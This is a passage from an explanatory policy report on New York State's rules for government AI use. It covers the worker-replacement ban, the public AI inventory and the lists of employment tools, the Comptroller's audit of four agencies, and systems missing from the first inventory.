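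The terms are undefined, but there is little evidence so far that agencies have become overcautious. Oneida County (2026) announced that its 911 center had begun using AI to handle non-emergency calls on March 10, less than a month after Hochul signed the second amendment. County Executive Anthony Picente told WRVO (2026) that operators "shouldn't" have to deal with such calls, which comes close to describing a transfer of duties. One county is weak evidence, especially as it had probably planned the system before the law changed. The Onondaga lawsuit may make other counties more careful.

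The unions argue that the ban protects public services as well as jobs. After Hochul signed the 2024 act, the Public Employees Federation praised her for understanding that "rank and file public employees deliver the actual services" New Yorkers need (PEF, 2024). Mario Cilento of the state AFL-CIO said that AI could make government more efficient but that its use had to respect public workers' contributions (Justin, 2024, *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI*). The Professional Staff Congress, the CUNY union, focused on jobs, saying the law would protect them as public employers embraced AI.

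Unions also want a say in how employers use AI. *Making AI Work for Labor* (Rodriguez, 2026) sets out the position of DC 37, New York City's largest municipal union, which accepts AI that supports employees but opposes AI that replaces union jobs or severely affects employees' duties. A DC 37 official said that the union needed to be "at the decision-making table". Section 80(10) indirectly helps unions gain that influence. An employer that wants to automate a protected duty has a strong reason to seek the union's agreement first, because a union that agrees is unlikely to sue. However, the law does not make such an agreement binding, and an individual employee might still object.

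The law's text supports the claim about jobs better than the claim about services. The ban keeps experienced people in work that affects the public, and a clerk may notice a desperate family that a program would miss. But the law sets no standard for the quality of that work, and it forbids replacing clerks with a system even if the system sorts claims more accurately. The ban also does not help applicants to a new program that uses AI from the start, because no employee has done that work.

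## What agencies must disclose and what they have disclosed

Two disclosure duties remain in force. The first is the state's public AI inventory, which covers systems that may "directly impact the public". The worker ban also applies only to these systems. The second duty requires each public body to post its own list of software for employment decisions.

### How the two duties work

Under section 103-e of the State Technology Law, as published by the New York State Senate, ITS tells state agencies what information to send for the inventory, including the purpose and uses of each system. Agencies must send this information at least 60 days before publication, or by October 31 for an inventory due on December 30. ITS then posts the inventory on the state's open data website and gives a copy to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers.

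ITS may withhold "certain information" if publishing it would endanger the security of the state's technology, or if the state's Freedom of Information Law allows ITS to withhold it. That law's exceptions include personal privacy and some police records. Section 103-e entitles ITS to any information it needs from an agency, so ITS does not have to accept an incomplete answer, but an agency that reports nothing faces no penalty.

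Nobody collects the lists of automated employment decision-making tools in one place. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies* (section 402) requires an agency that uses such a tool to describe it on its own website, give the date its use began and summarize its purpose. Section 402-a applies the same requirements to local governments, school districts and public universities, but the Senate's text qualifies both the duty to post a list and the list's contents with "to the extent feasible". The law does not define "feasible", so both a village without web staff and a large county that finds the task inconvenient could rely on the phrase.

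State agencies' first lists were due on December 30, 2025. Eleven months later, web searches turn up no list from any of them. Some lists may be hard to find, because agencies do not have to tell anyone where they post them. Perhaps few agencies had anything to post, because the definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 401* arguably leaves out software that only supports a manager's decision. Because an agency with no tools to list does not have to say so, the public cannot tell it from one that has ignored the law.

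The local lists due on December 30, 2026 will raise the same problem across far more public bodies. CSEA has told its members that employers must disclose these tools, so union officers may at least look for the lists.

### The policy that came before the law

The New York State Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) promised an AI inventory in its policy *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, issued on January 8, 2024, almost a year before Hochul signed the LOADinG Act, which required one. Section 103-e later adopted the policy's definition of an AI system with few changes. The policy gave agencies 180 days to report their systems after ITS issued guidance, but it set no deadline for the guidance.

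New York Focus describes the first inventory as a product of this policy. Since July 1, 2025, the statute has also required an inventory. ITS may amend its policy at any time, but only the legislature can cancel the December 30 deadline or narrow the statutory definition.

The policy also contained versions of the safeguards that the legislature repealed. It required staff to make the final decision on matters that affect the public and stated that "automated final decision systems are not permitted". Agencies had to assess each system's security, privacy and legal risks, name someone to check its output periodically, and tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot. An appendix gave examples of unacceptable uses, including fraud detection that "automatically takes actions that impact the public without human oversight". The invented fraud-scoring program would have broken this rule.

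Even with the human-review section repealed, state agencies were not free to automate benefit decisions. ITS revised its policy in March 2025, and the new version still required a risk assessment, a human overseer for systems whose decisions affect the public, and performance checks, according to DiNapoli (2025), in *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems*. Thomas DiNapoli is the State Comptroller, whose office audits state agencies. A policy is a weaker safeguard than a statute, however. The 2024 version let agencies ask ITS for exceptions and did not require them to publish their risk assessments.

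### What the Comptroller found at four agencies

On April 3, 2025, DiNapoli published an audit of how the policy was working. It covered January 2019 to November 2024, according to Government Technology. The auditors reviewed the policy and examined how AI was used at the Office for the Aging, the Department of Corrections and Community Supervision, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Department of Transportation. They also questioned officials and vendors. *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a* (2025), from the legal blog New York Public Personnel Law, describes the findings in detail.

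More than a year after issuing the policy, ITS had no inventory of AI systems and was still working out how to make one. It learned of a system only when an agency wanted to buy something or asked for help. It could not check whether agencies carried out their risk assessments. The policy contained two sentences on managing bias.

The Office for the Aging gives isolated older people a voice-activated companion that starts conversations and remembers what they say. Officials were unsure whether it counted as AI under the policy, but the auditors concluded that it did. The policy required the agency to oversee the device, but in practice only the user did. Officials said the vendor was responsible for ensuring accurate and appropriate responses, although the contract did not require this. They also said the vendor owned the recorded data, and they did not know whether it could use the data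 to build other products. The office showed the auditors satisfaction surveys that reported a 95 percent reduction in loneliness among users in 2023. This result is encouraging, but satisfaction surveys are a poor way to find out whether the device sometimes gives bad advice.

The corrections department uses AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls. Its contract had stronger data terms, since the department owned the recordings and the vendor needed consent to use them. But the department did not measure the software's error rate, even though a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary investigation of a prisoner.

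The DMV had its own AI committee and definition of AI, and it had decided that its facial recognition software was not AI. It had not consulted ITS, whose definition expressly includes computer vision. The auditors could not establish whether the system they had picked at the transportation department used AI. The vendor said the system used AI for other clients but not for the department.

None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed its systems for accuracy or bias, and only the DMV had a policy requiring such reviews. DiNapoli added in his article that one agency used voice recognition to confirm people's identities but had never tested the system's accuracy.

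The auditors examined only four of roughly 100 agencies, so their findings don't establish how common these failings are. But at three of the four, someone was unsure or mistaken about whether a system was AI, and an agency has to recognize a system as AI before it can report it. The auditors predicted that the coming inventory would not identify "all AI use cases", as New York Focus later pointed out.

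The audit made seven recommendations, including one that the DMV review its facial recognition system with ITS. The DMV generally disagreed with the findings but accepted the recommendations, and the other three agencies generally agreed with the audit. ITS said it was considering improvements and preparing training materials. A year later, Hochul extended AI training to the whole state workforce of more than 100,000 people, according to NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence [AI] education and training now available* (2026). DiNapoli planned to propose a law requiring regular independent audits of agencies' AI, arguing that vendors should not be the only ones to test the systems they sell.

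### The first inventory

Agencies began reporting their systems to ITS in March 2025, and on December 30 ITS published an inventory of 19 programs from 13 agencies. According to the catalog record for NY Open Data's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025), each entry lists the agency, vendor, product, main AI capability, and the system's purpose and use. The record mentions no field for error rates or bias tests, which the repealed impact assessments would have made public.

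The table shows eight of the 19 programs, as New York Focus describes them.

| Agency | Program | Use | Controversy over the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of State | Google Translate | Translating forms | None reported |
| Office for the Aging | AI companion robots | Reducing loneliness among older people | Faulted oversight in the 2025 audit |
| DMV | Two tools | Verifying documents; translating forms | None reported |
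| Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Dataminr | Monitoring threats | Criticism over surveillance of protesters |
| Department of Labor | Eightfold | Matching job seekers with jobs | Lawsuit over possibly illegal screening |
| Higher Education Services Corporation | AI-generated narration | Instructional materials | Class action alleging voice theft |
| Office for People With Developmental Disabilities | Driver-monitoring software | Detecting distracted driving | $4.25 million privacy settlement in 2025 |

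Several of these programs produce something that the public sees or hears. The statute's test is whether the software influences outcomes that bear on people's safety, welfare or rights, although some agencies may have read "directly impact the public" to mean that the public comes into contact with the software. A translated form could meet the statute's test if a mistranslation causes someone to lose a benefit, but narration for instructional materials probably does not.

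The Eightfold platform shows how the two disclosure duties differ. The Department of Labor told New York Focus that it uses Eightfold to "augment the job matching the Department has always done". Software that influences hiring belongs in the inventory, but the department does not have to include it on its list of employment tools if it only augments human decisions.

### What the inventory left out

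The most striking omission is the DMV's facial recognition system, which the department has used to detect fraud since 2010. The DMV did report two other tools. The audit had already found that the facial recognition system met the state's definition of AI, and a false match could interfere with someone's driver's license. The DMV did not respond to New York Focus's questions, so it is unclear whether the department still considers the system exempt or reported it and asked ITS to withhold it.

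The State Police do not appear in the disclosures. State contract records show that they use Dataminr, the same product that the homeland security division disclosed. A spokesperson said that the police use it "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations", and that they follow the state's AI policy. But a notification can still influence where officers go and whom they watch. Neither the State Police nor ITS would say whether the police had submitted any programs for review.

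The Office of Children and Family Services is also missing, although it has publicized a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers. New York Focus argues that the reporting duty should cover contractors. The statute is less clear. It refers to "state agency artificial intelligence systems", and the office could argue that the software belongs to the subcontractor and is used only to train staff. However, child welfare is one of the fields the statute names, and software that evaluates caseworkers may change how they treat families.

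New York Focus also found that at least seven county social services departments use AI chatbots to handle calls, which have increased since eligibility rules changed for programs such as SNAP. None of the chatbots is in the inventory. This looks like a weaker example of noncompliance, because section 103-e covers only state agencies, not counties. The ITS policy also applied to local governments that use technology the state administers. Onondaga County said it had told state officials about its chatbot and would take part in the next round. The other six counties did not respond.

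State money also pays for AI that no state agency has to report. The Division of Criminal Justice Services runs a grant program for police technology that has paid for AI-powered license plate readers. Hochul announced another $75 million for the program in July 2026. The division told New York Focus that ITS had found that the division used no products that met the definition of AI, and that it does not track AI use by the police departments it funds. Yet data from the license plate readers flow into intelligence centers that the division maintains.

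### Why agencies could report so little

In February 2026, legislators questioned ITS director Dru Rai about the inventory at a budget hearing. Rai acknowledged that 19 programs seemed low but was not sure whether that was because submissions had been withheld for safety or privacy. He guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be". The statute lets ITS decide what to withhold, so its director might have been expected to know. ITS has not published the number of withheld entries, though it could presumably do so without revealing what they contain.

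An agency may also leave out a tool because it doesn't think it has to report it. For example, if software decides the order in which staff read permit applications, one official might call it an internal tool because a person still decides every application. Another might report it because applicants placed last wait months longer. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, gave New York Focus similar examples, including software that flags cases for investigation, and said that agencies could reach different conclusions about them.

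The state's own instructions are closer to the first official's reading. The 2024 policy let each agency "reasonably" determine, in consultation with ITS, what directly affects the public. A note published with the inventory says it omits "back-office or purely internal AI tools". Section 103-e contains no such exclusion. Under the statute, a program that staff use only internally belongs in the inventory if it meaningfully influences who receives a benefit.

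Agencies also have reasons to prefer the narrow reading. Listing a system attracts questions from reporters and legislators. It also comes close to admitting that the worker ban applies to the system, and a union could cite the entry in a dispute. There is no evidence that any agency left out a system for these reasons, but the law does nothing to counter the incentive.

ITS could check these judgments by using its power to demand information. It apparently did little checking in the first round, since the inventory carries a disclaimer that ITS has not "independently validated" the entries. ITS also would not tell New York Focus how many agencies had submitted programs or which agencies had to take part. Some agencies outside the 13 may have nothing to report, and nobody outside the government can tell how many, so the figure can't be read as a 13 percent compliance rate.

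Other governments have had mixed results. California reported that none of its agencies used high-risk AI in 2025, despite public controversies over several programs. Langevin considers the federal inventory more successful. Federal agencies must determine whether a system could harm people's civil rights, privacy, health or safety, and systems with greater potential impact go through several stages of review. New York could adopt much of this through ITS guidance, without a new law.

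### The June 2026 policy changes and the second round

ITS revised its policy again in June 2026. According to New York Focus, the duty to report systems for the inventory now applies to "state agencies" rather than "state entities", and ITS has not said whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) must report. The change may make little difference to the MTA, because the 2024 policy already excluded public authorities and only encouraged them to follow it. For the employment lists, however, the act's first amendment, as printed by the New York State Senate, counts public authorities as state agencies, so the MTA must post a list if it uses such tools.

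In the other reported change, ITS deleted a provision that would have required some agencies, including the Department of Labor, to carry out risk assessments jointly with ITS. Agencies now do them largely on their own. This fits what Rai told Senator Gonzalez in February, when she asked how his office was handling the risks of Eightfold: "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk." The Department of Labor says it completed a risk assessment of Eightfold, but it did not tell New York Focus whether it had taken further precautions because of the lawsuit.

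The deletion is hard to reconcile with the audit, which attributed many of the problems it found to weak central oversight. The Office for the Aging and the DMV had both failed to recognize their own systems as AI, and an agency that makes that mistake will not start a risk assessment. Still, agencies usually know their own programs better than ITS does, which is a fair argument for giving them the main responsibility.

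ITS spokesperson Scott Reif defended the state's record to New York Focus, saying the office had recently given agencies more documentation and training to improve their reporting, but he gave no details. ITS published the first inventory on the day the law required. Better training could fix honest mistakes about what counts as AI, but it would not help with systems that agencies know about and prefer not to list.

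Agencies had to submit information for the second inventory by October 31, 2026, and ITS must publish the inventory by December 30. No results were public by early December.
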